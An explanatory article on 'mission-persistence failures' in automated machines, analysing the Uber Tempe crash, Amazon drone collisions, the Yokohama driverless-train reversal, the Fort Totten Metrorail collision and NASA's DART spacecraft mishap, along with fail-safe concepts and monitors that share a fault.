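# Mission-persistence failures: how damaged or faulty autonomous vehicles, trains, drones and spacecraft kept going and collided

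## What counts as a mission-persistence failure

A mission-persistence failure happens when an automatic machine has a fault that should end or change its task, but carries on until it hits something or somebody stops it. These machines include self-driving cars, driverless trains, delivery drones and self-steering spacecraft, and the mission can be any task, even delivering a parcel across town. The term is descriptive and does not come from safety standards. Accident investigators tend to describe the same events as sensor failures, software errors or lapses of supervision.

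An ordinary breakdown is something else. If a truck's brakes give out on a hill, the truck cannot stop. In a mission-persistence failure the machine usually could stop, at least for a while, and nothing makes it do so. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. A fault was present in the machine or its control system.
2. The machine kept pursuing its task, or kept carrying out its last command.
3. That continuation caused the collision or the danger.

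The condition about the fault excludes cases where every part works but the system was not designed for the situation it meets. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) follows ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, and defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail. It distinguishes faults from insufficient specification, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448. A cracked camera is a fault, but if the camera works and the car's software has no category for a horse-drawn cart, the specification is insufficient. A check for broken parts will not detect that problem.

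The causation condition is met only if stopping or changing the task would have avoided the harm or clearly reduced it, which is often uncertain. In November 2026 an Amazon drone in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fiber-optic cable as it climbed away from a backyard and lost a propeller. According to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, it flew on with difficulty and came down on the garage next door. The drone had a fault and kept flying, but without the propeller it had to come down somewhere. The garage lost only a few shingles, and it is hard to show that ending the flight sooner would have done less damage.

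### Five chances to stop a cart

A hypothetical cart carries meals through a hospital at walking pace. A sensor counts the turns of one wheel, and the cart's computer uses the count to calculate how far the cart has gone along the corridor. The sensor breaks and starts to miss every fourth turn. After 40 meters, the computer calculates that the cart has gone only 30, so the cart has passed the ward door where it should have stopped and keeps driving toward a staircase at the end of the corridor.

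A person or the system has to notice the fault. A silent sensor would be easy to catch, but when a faulty sensor still sends believable numbers, the computer can only detect the error by comparing them with something else, such as a marker on the wall. The comparison is worthless if it relies on the same faulty data, which is roughly what happened to NASA's DART spacecraft in 2005.

If the marker does reveal a ten-meter gap, the cause still needs to be diagnosed. If a porter shoved the cart or a decorator moved the marker, the cart should correct its position and carry on. It should give up the trip only if a sensor is broken. A wrong diagnosis can send the cart back to work even though the alarm was valid. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco made a similar mistake in 2023 and kept moving with a pedestrian underneath it.

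The next step is the decision to stop. Even after a fault is correctly diagnosed, the vehicle will keep going unless a rule or a person makes it stop. If the designers wrote "finish the current delivery, then report for repair", the cart will complete its delivery even though it has detected the fault.

The computer's stop command then has to reach the motors, and a nurse who presses "stop" on a tablet needs a working radio connection to the cart. A loose cable or a dead spot in the Wi-Fi can leave the motors still following their last command, which was to go forward.

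Finally, the cart has to stop safely. Cutting the power is fine on a level floor, but on a ramp the cart may roll, and in front of an operating theater it may block a patient on a stretcher.

The whole sequence fails if any one step fails. If each of the five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the sequence would work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the steps are rarely independent, because one broken part can disrupt several at once.

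### The vocabulary of stopping

A **fault** is a defect or abnormal state in a part, signal or program, whether or not it has been detected. A dead battery in a smoke alarm is a fault even if nobody has pressed the test button. A **fail-safe** machine responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, usually stopped or without power, like a gas stove whose valve shuts when the flame goes out. A **fail-operational** machine can keep working after a fault, at least long enough to reach safety, like a laptop that runs on its battery when the cord is pulled out. Stolte and colleagues would reserve "fail-operational" for machines that lose no performance, but they found engineers using it in several senses.

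**Degraded mode** falls between the two and is a restricted way of operating that a machine enters after it detects a fault. A car engine's "limp-home" mode, for example, lets the driver continue the trip at reduced speed.

For automated vehicles, the usual goal after a serious fault is a **minimal risk condition**. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. For example, a driver with a flat tire reaches one by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. The **minimal risk maneuver** is the driving that gets the vehicle there, such as steering out of traffic and braking.

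Stolte and colleagues point out that a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. A drafting paper from the previous month, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), shifts the wording slightly, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. Guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs allows for quite different outcomes: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, or driving to the nearest parking spot.

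The standards also differ on what performs the maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that ISO/TR 4804 assigns it to the driving system itself, ISO 21448 doesn't specify, and one researcher uses a separate system. The difference matters if the driving system has broken. According to iTeh Standards' summary of *ISO 23793-1* (2024), that standard sorts the maneuvers into types and sets test procedures for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in the lane. It doesn't cover how the vehicle detects that it needs to stop, which was the hospital cart's first problem.

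An **independent monitor** is a safety check with its own sensors and logic, separate from the system it watches. A simple example is the cut-out under an electric kettle's heating element, which breaks the circuit if the kettle boils dry, even when the ordinary steam switch has stuck. A **common-cause failure** is one fault that disables both a function and the safeguard against its failure. For example, a fire that starts in the fuse box can cut the power to a fire alarm that runs on house current.

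**Lost link** is the loss of the radio connection between an unmanned craft and its operator. A **kill switch** is a separate control that cuts a machine's power or propulsion, like the safety cord on a treadmill. A **flight termination system** ends a flight on purpose by cutting thrust or destroying the vehicle, bringing the aircraft down.

**Termination authority** is the recognized right and duty of a person or device to end a mission, as a boxing referee may stop a fight even if both boxers want to continue. An **abort rule** sets the conditions for giving up in advance, as when a hiker decides at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock even if he hasn't reached the summit.

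### Tempe: a car in working order

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The crash looks like a clear case of a machine that kept going when it should have stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system's main sensors were radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

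| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
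| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily from left to right. Instead, it assumed a goal typical of the new label, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

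The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay allowed time for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to step in, but no alert sounded during it. Afterward, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the crash. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause.

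The car did not persist in spite of a fault, so this case does not meet the first of the three conditions. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor. The software did what its designers had written it to do, which Stolte and colleagues would call insufficient specification.

If every foreseeable weakness of a design counts as a fault, every crash of an automated car becomes a mission-persistence failure, and the term no longer separates one kind of crash from another. It is still reasonable to object that the label changed more than half a dozen times in under five seconds, and that a more cautious designer could have built a better car, one that slowed down when such changes suggested its perception was not working. The one-second delay comes closest to real persistence, since the car held its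 course after its own software had registered the danger. By then, though, preventing the crash would have taken harder braking than the design permitted, and bad prediction had already used up the seconds that mattered most.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, which used separate logic, whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, made its own software retain an object's history when the object's label changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one.

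### Tolleson: the second drone

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) quotes a police sergeant who described the drones as flying "back to back", which suggests one was close behind the other.

Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 that morning, and the next scan was not due until midday. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. It reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route ran at about 200 feet above the ground. According to the NTSB's text on the first drone, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), the drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, some 150 feet short of the crane. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and began to investigate. The second drone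 left the delivery center at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, and struck the same crane at about 9:58 (NTSB Reports, 2025).

Amazon completed an internal review within a day or so. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology. DroneXL considered that premature. The criticism is fair, because the MK30 is supposed to detect and avoid obstacles in flight, and both drones flew into a large stationary one in clear daylight. Still, two separate aircraft are unlikely to develop the same broken part on the same morning. A limitation shared by all MK30s seems more likely, perhaps in how well they detect a thin lattice boom. If so, the case resembles Tempe, and neither drone was continuing its mission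 despite a fault.

The delivery operation as a whole, however, meets all three conditions, judging by the timings alone. An aircraft had vanished during a delivery flight, which is an abnormal state for such an operation. The next aircraft then took off and flew into the same obstacle. Keeping it on the ground would have prevented the second strike.

The timings don't show whether anyone at Amazon knew. A pilot monitors MK30 flights, according to the head of a drone-traffic company in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, but the NTSB's text does not include what that pilot saw at 9:49 or whether there was a rule for pausing launches. A sudden silence might have looked like a lost link, but a rule such as "launch nothing along a route where the last drone has disappeared" would have worked without anyone knowing why the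 drone had disappeared. The NTSB's record is a factual report that gives no probable cause, and no final report appears to be public more than a year later. Amazon resumed flights two days after the strikes, with extra visual inspections for cranes.

### Carrying on by default

This behavior can come from the way control programs are built, even though the machine doesn't want to finish its job. A control program typically runs in a loop that reads the sensors, compares the result with the target and sends a command, many times a second. The loop ends on arrival. To make it end earlier, a programmer has to add a branch with its own stopping condition, which depends on signals that may be wrong. If that condition is never met, the program keeps sending similar commands. A thermostat heats a house all night with the front door open for the same reason.

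A machine that resisted a stop would act to keep the order from reaching it or taking effect, whereas the hospital cart never receives one. Uber's test car did not resist either. The operator could disengage the system at once by touching the brake, the accelerator or the wheel, pushing down a red knob, or unbuckling her seat belt. When she took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact, it handed over control. The practical test is to deliver a clear stop order. If the machine stops, the problem was in getting the order made or delivered.

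Designers sometimes deliberately make a vehicle more likely to keep going, because needless stops also do harm. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent such stops. DroneXL reports that in December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones being tested in Oregon mistook rain for the ground, shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up and fell.

People also tend to stick with their original plan even when changing circumstances call for a new one. Psychologists call this deep-rooted tendency **plan continuation bias**. In a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes found it in at least nine of the 19 airline accidents they studied. One was American Airlines Flight 1420, whose crew continued their landing at Little Rock in 1999 as a thunderstorm moved over the airport, and 11 people died. The pilots had received warnings piecemeal, and flying the approach left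 them less and less attention to judge whether it would succeed.

The bias can also keep a fleet of drones in the air. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports the NTSB's finding that a pilot lost control of 43 drones at a 2024 holiday show in Orlando and chose to continue the performance. One drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. Stopping the show might not have spared him, since that drone was airborne for less than a minute. The pilot also told investigators that intervening could have created new hazards.

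Airlines' main defense is an abort rule. If the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path at a set height (1,000 feet at one airline Berman and Dismukes discuss), the crew should break off the landing. Berman and Dismukes urge airlines to treat such limits as hard rules when training and checking pilots, because pilots who treat them as advice and land safely anyway gradually come to accept more risk.

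## Faults that look like normal operation: two automatic trains

An abort rule works only if the system detects the fault that should trigger it. In Yokohama in 2019, a wire snapped inside a driverless train, and in Washington in 2009, a stretch of track stopped detecting the trains on it. Both times the control system kept receiving the signals that working equipment would have sent, so it kept the trains moving.

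Railways have long guarded against broken parts by allowing a train to move only while a live signal permits it. If the signal disappears for any reason, such as a dispatcher switching it off, a chewed cable or a dead battery, the train brakes. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) pairs this fail-safe rule with a "closed-loop" rule, which requires equipment to verify every condition for a movement before it starts and throughout. When a signaling device fails in a way that endangers trains, railway engineers call it a wrong-side failure.

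The lost-signal rule can fail if a device treats a missing signal as "no change", as in Yokohama, or if a stray signal replaces the missing one, as in Washington.

### Yokohama: the wrong way out of the station

The Kanazawa Seaside Line runs small rubber-tired trains on 10.8 kilometers of concrete track, and since 1994 they have run with no staff on board. At 8:15 p.m. on June 1, 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita, one end of the line, for the other end. Instead it set off toward the end of the track, 24.5 meters away, and eight seconds later it hit the buffer at about 25 km/h, though the buffer could only handle impacts at up to 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021). Early news reports counted 14 injured,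 and the operator had too few staff at the station to keep track of everyone.

The board traced the direction command through the train's wiring. Equipment in the station sent the command "outbound", meaning away from Shin-Sugita, and a unit on the train passed it on over two wires. The desk wire made the first car the front of the train, and the F wire gave the direction to the motor controllers in three of the cars. Inbound trips used a second desk wire and an R wire in the same way. The F wire had broken in the first car, so only the desk wire carried the outbound command.

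The train then reported its direction back to the station, and it took that report from the desk wire. The station equipment compared "outbound" with "outbound", found a match and sent the departure command 14 seconds later. The order to apply power traveled over yet another wire, which was intact. What the motors did next depended on the F and R wires:

| F wire | R wire | Response of the motor controllers |
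|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Error: do not drive |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction |

The manufacturer had designed the controllers to treat two live wires as an error, but to keep the last direction if both wires were dead. That direction was inbound, so the train drove inbound. Holding the last value is dangerous whenever that value means "go", as with the frozen throttle of the Airspeeder, an unmanned racing aircraft.

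The memory also hid the fault for at least half an hour. The F wire had broken during an earlier outbound trip, which left Shin-Sugita at 7:15. The controllers used the stored direction for the rest of that trip, and it was correct. On the way back the R wire was live and the train ran normally. The stored direction was wrong only at the next reversal. The train's recorder had logged the moment the F wire went dead, but nothing acted on the entry.

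An ordinary Japanese train would have stayed where it was, because its power command reaches the motors only if a direction command is already present. The line's older trains, the 1000 series, sent the two commands separately, but their motor controllers had no memory and could not drive without a live direction wire. The newer 2000 series combined the older trains' wiring with a controller made for ordinary trains. Both had worked well in their original trains, but the combination could drive a train in a direction nobody had commanded.

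The train had a detector for backward running, which its manufacturer had designed for trains that roll back slowly while starting uphill. It applied the emergency brake if the wheels turned against the commanded direction at 3 to 20 km/h for more than a second. The wheel sensors registered the true direction throughout, but the detector took the commanded direction from the F and R wires, and with both dead it stayed inactive. One broken wire had therefore both sent the train the wrong way and disabled the safeguard against it, a common-cause failure.

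The track had one more safeguard, a section beyond the normal stopping point that triggers an emergency stop if a train runs through it too fast. A train picks up such signals through the antenna at its front, but the desk wire had made the first car the front, and that car was now at the back. Its antenna received a signal that allowed 40 km/h until it entered the protected section, 86 millimeters of travel after the fifth car had hit the buffer. The emergency brake probably came on only because the jolt opened a side door.

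The dispatchers had no warning before the train left. The board notes that a crew would be expected to notice the wrong direction and stop the train, but the Seaside Line train had no crew to act as this last safeguard. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) traces the fundamental cause to a motor control system modeled on trains with crews.

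### Sixty-three design meetings

The F wire had lightweight insulation, 0.4 millimeters thick, which suited a train on rubber tires. The wire ran in a bundle of 107 wires and cables that rested on the edge of a stainless steel plate. Laser cutting had left this edge square and rough. Over six years and 522,000 kilometers, vibration wore through the insulation until the wire touched the steel, short-circuited and melted apart.

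The workers who laid the bundle could not see the edge behind it. Their checklist did not cover the wires' position at that point. The factory's electrical test checked only whether the wire conducted electricity, and the wire passed. Eleven days before the accident, an inspection recorded the wiring as "good".

A circuit breaker nearly prevented the crash. When the Japan Transport Safety Board re-enacted the short circuit, a surge of about four times the breaker's 15-ampere rating lasted roughly a quarter of a second, too briefly to trip it. The breaker was rated that high because it also supplied the motor controllers. The board concluded that a separate 5-ampere breaker for the direction wires would very likely have tripped, and the loss of power would have applied the emergency brake.

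The operator and the vehicle manufacturer held 32 design reviews between December 2008 and June 2010, and 31 more meetings that included the device makers. None of them covered a break in the direction wires, but the reviews did change which wires the train reported from. In the original design, the train reported from the F and R wires. But a train that overshot its mark in a station could back up a little by itself, which reversed the F and R wires but not the train's overall direction. The station equipment would then have registered a mismatch. To avoid that false error, the reviewers switched the report to the desk wires, as on the older trains. This removed the only comparison that would have exposed the broken F wire.

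The companies also disagreed, without knowing it, about who was responsible for what. The operator believed that the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the whole train. The vehicle manufacturer, which had never designed this kind of train, believed that each device maker was responsible for its own device's safety. The manufacturer relied on the backward-running detector to catch any unintended reversal, but the detector's maker considered this an auxiliary function. The maker of the motor controllers assumed that no power command would arrive without a valid direction.

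The board recommended that Japan's transport ministry require railways and manufacturers to settle these responsibilities before design begins, search systematically for hazards and verify the finished design against them. It suggested two methods for the search: fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from the failure of each part to its effects. Applying the second method to the F wire leads to the last row of the table.

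Japan's six other operators of driverless lines already had a better design, which compared the direction at several points, including the motor controllers, and kept the train still if any of them disagreed. The Seaside Line now does much the same. Its trains report their direction from the F and R wires, which form a loop so that a break shows up at the far end. The motor controllers drive only if exactly one of the two wires is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the wheels turn while both are dead. The operator also removed the relay for backing up after an overshoot, which was the reason trains had reported their direction from the desk wire. Ishida and Yamamoto report that a council of the ministry and the seven operators has since confirmed that these lines are safe.

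### Fort Totten: a train disappears

Metrorail, the Washington subway, detects trains with track circuits. Its tracks are divided into about 3,000 electrically separate blocks, each with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The transmitter feeds a coded signal into the rails. If the block is empty, the signal reaches the receiver, which energizes a relay, and the system registers the block as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver. The relay loses power, and the system registers the block as occupied and holds back the trains behind.

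A snapped cable or a dead transmitter also drops the relay, which stops trains unnecessarily but safely. The dangerous failure is a signal that reaches the receiver without passing through the rails.

This happened north of Fort Totten station in June 2009, in a 738-foot block called B2-304. The NTSB found that the transmitter's amplifier was producing stray pulses, known as parasitic oscillation, which spread through the metal racks in the equipment room to the receiver. Because the pulses were synchronized with the coded signal, the receiver registered them as that signal. A train in the block would weaken the signal sent through the rails, but the stray pulses would still reach the receiver and make the block appear empty.

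On June 17, a crew replaced the part that connects the transmitter to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent to make the circuit work. At that setting, the stray pulses were strong enough to keep the relay energized. For the next five days, B2-304 missed almost every train that passed. In later tests, the problem disappeared at both 30 and 60 percent.

From inside a train, this looked like ordinary traffic. Metrorail's protection system sends each train a maximum speed through the rails, but only in blocks where it detects a train. A train entering B2-304 went undetected, so it lost its speed command and its limit fell to zero, as the lost-signal rule requires. It slowed, coasted into the next block, was detected again and sped up. Operators were used to such dips in speed when trains bunched up, and the NTSB found no record that anyone reported this one.

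On the afternoon of June 22, train 214 entered the block at only about 25 mph because its operator was driving manually and keeping back from another train. When the train lost its speed command, the fail-safe rule worked as designed and stopped it before it reached the next block, leaving it where the system could not detect it.

Train 112, following under automatic control, had also stopped. At 4:57:20 p.m., with the track ahead registering as vacant, its speed command went from 0 to 55 mph and it began to accelerate. Because the track curved, the operator could see part of train 214 from about 1,180 feet away, but all of it only from 470 feet. She pressed the emergency brake button, but the train was still going 49 mph at impact, according to the NTSB. She and eight other people on her train died, and rescuers took 52 people to hospitals.

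Even if she had braked as soon as the whole train came into view, the trains would have collided at about 24 mph, with roughly a quarter of the energy of the actual crash. If she had braked three seconds later, they would have collided at 44 mph. She first had to realize that the train ahead was standing still and that her own was not going to brake for it. In her few months on the job, the automatic system had probably stopped and restarted her train correctly many times. The NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to avoid a collision.

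Fort Totten counts as a mission-persistence failure even though train 112 had an operator on board. A faulty control system drove the train on, and the train would have hit nothing if it had stayed where it was. This classification requires counting the whole control system as the machine, including the racks at Fort Totten station, because train 112 itself was working. The operator was a kind of independent monitor who could watch the track and brake the train herself, but the curve gave her too little warning. Yokohama is the clearer example because the fault and the motors were in the same train and nobody on board was supervising it.

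### Warnings from 2005

Four years earlier, in June 2005, another Metrorail block failed to detect a train that had stopped in the tunnel near Rosslyn station. The operator of the next train, which was running automatically, noticed that it was not slowing down and stopped it about 50 feet short of the first. When the trains moved up, his stopped in the same block and also went undetected. The operator of the train behind him used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short of his train.

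Engineers at the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, suspected a short between two cables but never proved it. They replaced every component of the circuit, and one engineer kept the old modules in his office. Investigators tested those modules in 2009 and found the same kind of stray pulses as at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988, as far back as the records went.

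The near-collisions led to two good tools, one of which was a better track-circuit test. To simulate a train, technicians lay a conductor with a small known resistance across the rails and see whether the relay drops. Under a 2005 bulletin, they were to do this in the middle of a block as well as at the transmitter end, because a circuit could pass at the ends and still fail to detect a train in between. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew the new procedure. A maintenance crew that tested B2-304 after the June 17 repair thought one test near the transmitter was enough. The circuit passed that test but failed when investigators tested it in the middle.

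The leader of the repair crew said that she had tested three points and that the circuit had detected all three. The recorded data are too erratic to confirm or refute this. She also said that the circuit had detected the first passenger train of the morning, but the data contradict this.

The other tool was a program that searched the stored data for trains that appeared to leave a block impossibly fast, flagging any block that turned vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied. Four Metrorail cars are about 300 feet long, so clearing a block in three seconds would take 68 mph, and the Red Line's limit was 59. The engineers recommended running the program once a month, but WMATA could find no records showing that anyone had. A monthly run would have had only about one chance in six of falling within the five days when B2-304 was failing, while a daily run would very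 probably have caught the fault.

A more obvious symptom was that B2-304 kept flickering between vacant and occupied after the repair, with no train nearby. The crew reported this, and somebody opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but no one had acted on it by the time of the collision. "The mentality now is move trains," the crew's supervisor told investigators. Controllers were unlikely to notice the flickering, because the software produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, classed them as minor and deleted any that went unacknowledged for a minute.

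The NTSB named two probable causes: the failure of the circuit modules and WMATA's failure to make the better test standard practice. It also criticized the manufacturer for not providing a maintenance plan that would reveal stray signals. A 1980 analysis of how Metrorail trains might collide had left out failures in the train control equipment, a gap much like the one in Yokohama's design reviews. In late 2009, WMATA tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 with stray pulses in both transmitter and receiver, including eight where the pulses were strong enough to need correction. The NTSB considered the remaining risk unacceptable and recommended that WMATA remove all modules of that generation.

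### Commanded state and actual state

Engineers distinguish a machine's **commanded state**, which is what the control system has ordered, from its **actual state**, which is what the machine is doing. In Yokohama, the station equipment needed the train's actual direction, but the desk wire returned the equipment's own command. The returned signal therefore matched the command regardless of what the motors did.

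Fort Totten is a harder case because a track circuit is supposed to measure the actual state. Its receiver started picking up the circuit's own transmitter through the racks, so the reading no longer reflected what was on the track. Checking what the machine is doing, rather than what it was told to do, is therefore not enough. The reading also has to come through the physical thing in question, the wheels or the rails, by a path that nothing else can imitate. A practical test is to make the machine misbehave on purpose and see whether the reading changes, as the test in the middle of the block did.

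If one path can fail unnoticed, the system needs a second source, and in Washington its own records could have been one. A train that was just in one block and has not appeared in the next must still be somewhere between them. But the protection system calculated speed commands from the latest readings alone, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Keeping a record of the train's last position would have helped, since a train cannot vanish between two blocks. In Yokohama, however, the crash happened because the system kept an old command, which can go out of date as soon as the train reverses.

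These checks cost money and cause needless stops. Yokohama's fix was relatively cheap because the trains already had wheel sensors and the changes were mostly to wiring and software, though the trains could no longer back up automatically after an overshoot. Washington's options were more expensive. The NTSB listed a backup detection system, a separate system for tracking trains and real-time monitoring of the existing data. WMATA chose to develop the monitoring, and considered letting it cut off speed commands around a suspect block. It first needed a method with fewer false alarms, because stopping trains for each of the 8,000 weekly alarms would have meant about 48 stops an hour.

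### Washington returns to automatic operation

After the collision, WMATA had operators drive every train manually. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that automatic driving did not cause the crash. This is true in the narrow sense that the fault was in train detection, which also sets the speed limit for manually driven trains, so an operator would have seen the same false 55 mph on the console. Manual driving left the track circuits unrepaired, but a train would no longer respond to a false reading unless an operator acted on it.

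Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024. By the following April, Red Line trains had overrun their stopping points in stations about 220 times, compared with 144 times across the entire system in 2023, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). A safety watchdog advised against extending automatic driving to other lines. In early tests, trains on the Yellow and Green lines then had 37 percent fewer overruns than those on the Red Line, and both lines switched to automatic driving in May. The last three lines followed on June 15, 2025.

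The approval came with conditions, and the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025) mentions six for the last three lines. That November, Metrorail was still adjusting car software that had contributed to the overruns. An overrun is far less dangerous than a lost train, but it is also a mismatch between the commanded and actual state, and everybody on the platform can see it.

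WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) reports no safety issues or red-signal violations in automatic mode in the first six months. This is encouraging but weak evidence about rare faults, because the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains for at least 16 years before anyone noticed. Operators still ride in the cab, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that Metrorail does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when trains share a single track or when people are working on the line.

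In April 2026, WMATA's board approved a $913 million plan for the Red Line that includes platform doors and could bring fully automated, driverless trains by 2032, according to FOX 5's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. Ryan (2026), in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*, quotes a union representative who calls driverless trains premature while some $15 billion of repairs are outstanding. WMATA argues that the aging system is itself a safety problem and that human error is hard to reduce with the present design. New signaling could retire equipment of the kind that failed at Fort Totten, but two operators prevented the collisions near Rosslyn in 2005, and a driverless Red Line would need equipment that can do the same. The safety commission told FOX 5 that this level of automation must pass safety certification before it carries passengers.

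## Safety monitors that share the fault: the DART spacecraft

A second source of information protects a machine only if a fault in the first cannot corrupt it too. In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was meant to approach. Its collision-avoidance system switched on 83 seconds before the impact. But that system took its distance and speed from the same navigation software that was steering DART, and both values were wrong.

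DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was meant to find MUBLCOM, an aging military communications satellite, and maneuver around it without help from the ground. Orbital Sciences, which built both spacecraft, proposed the mission in 2001 for $47 million, and the cost had reached $110 million by launch. NASA withheld the 70-page accident report because export rules for military technology covered parts of it. The public account comes mainly from NASA's ten-page summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, and a press conference by the chief investigator, Scott Croomes, which SpaceNews (2006) covered.

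### Eleven hours in orbit

DART reached orbit on April 15 and worked as planned for about eight hours, though ground operators noticed something odd in its navigation. It moved to about 40 kilometers behind MUBLCOM and 7.5 kilometers below it. Then it began to close in, and it used far more fuel than planned.

On the long approach, DART located itself by GPS, with two receivers of its own and a third on MUBLCOM. For the last few hundred meters, it had a laser sensor that detected reflections from targets on the satellite. Between 500 and 200 meters, this sensor gave only the direction to MUBLCOM. Closer in, it could also measure the distance, but the software would switch to that mode only after DART had flown through a waypoint 200 meters behind MUBLCOM. The waypoint was an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 meters, and DART missed it by less than two meters.

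From then on, the laser sensor supplied an increasingly accurate direction but no distance, so DART could aim at MUBLCOM but could not measure how far away it was. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 meters per second, but its navigation software calculated that it was 130 meters from MUBLCOM and backing away at 0.3 meters per second.

The collision pushed MUBLCOM into an orbit between 5.5 and 9.5 kilometers higher, according to FlightGlobal. The satellite restarted itself and resumed normal operation. Nearly four minutes after the collision, DART calculated that its fuel was almost gone and began its retirement maneuvers. About 30 percent of the fuel was left, but the software had also overestimated how fast DART was using it. Nobody yet knew that the two spacecraft had touched. DART had met none of its 14 objectives for the close approach.

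### Estimates, measurements and gain

Sensor readings are noisy, so a spacecraft's software keeps a running estimate of position and speed. A **navigation filter** corrects this estimate whenever a measurement arrives. It first predicts the new position from the old position and the speed, then moves the prediction part of the way toward the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

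The **gain** sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the measurement, and in this simple case it lies between 0 and 1. If the filter predicts a distance of 100 meters and GPS measures 110, a gain of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 105 meters, and a gain of 0.1 gives 101. A high gain makes the estimate jump with every noisy reading, while a low gain makes it smoother but lets errors in the estimate last longer.

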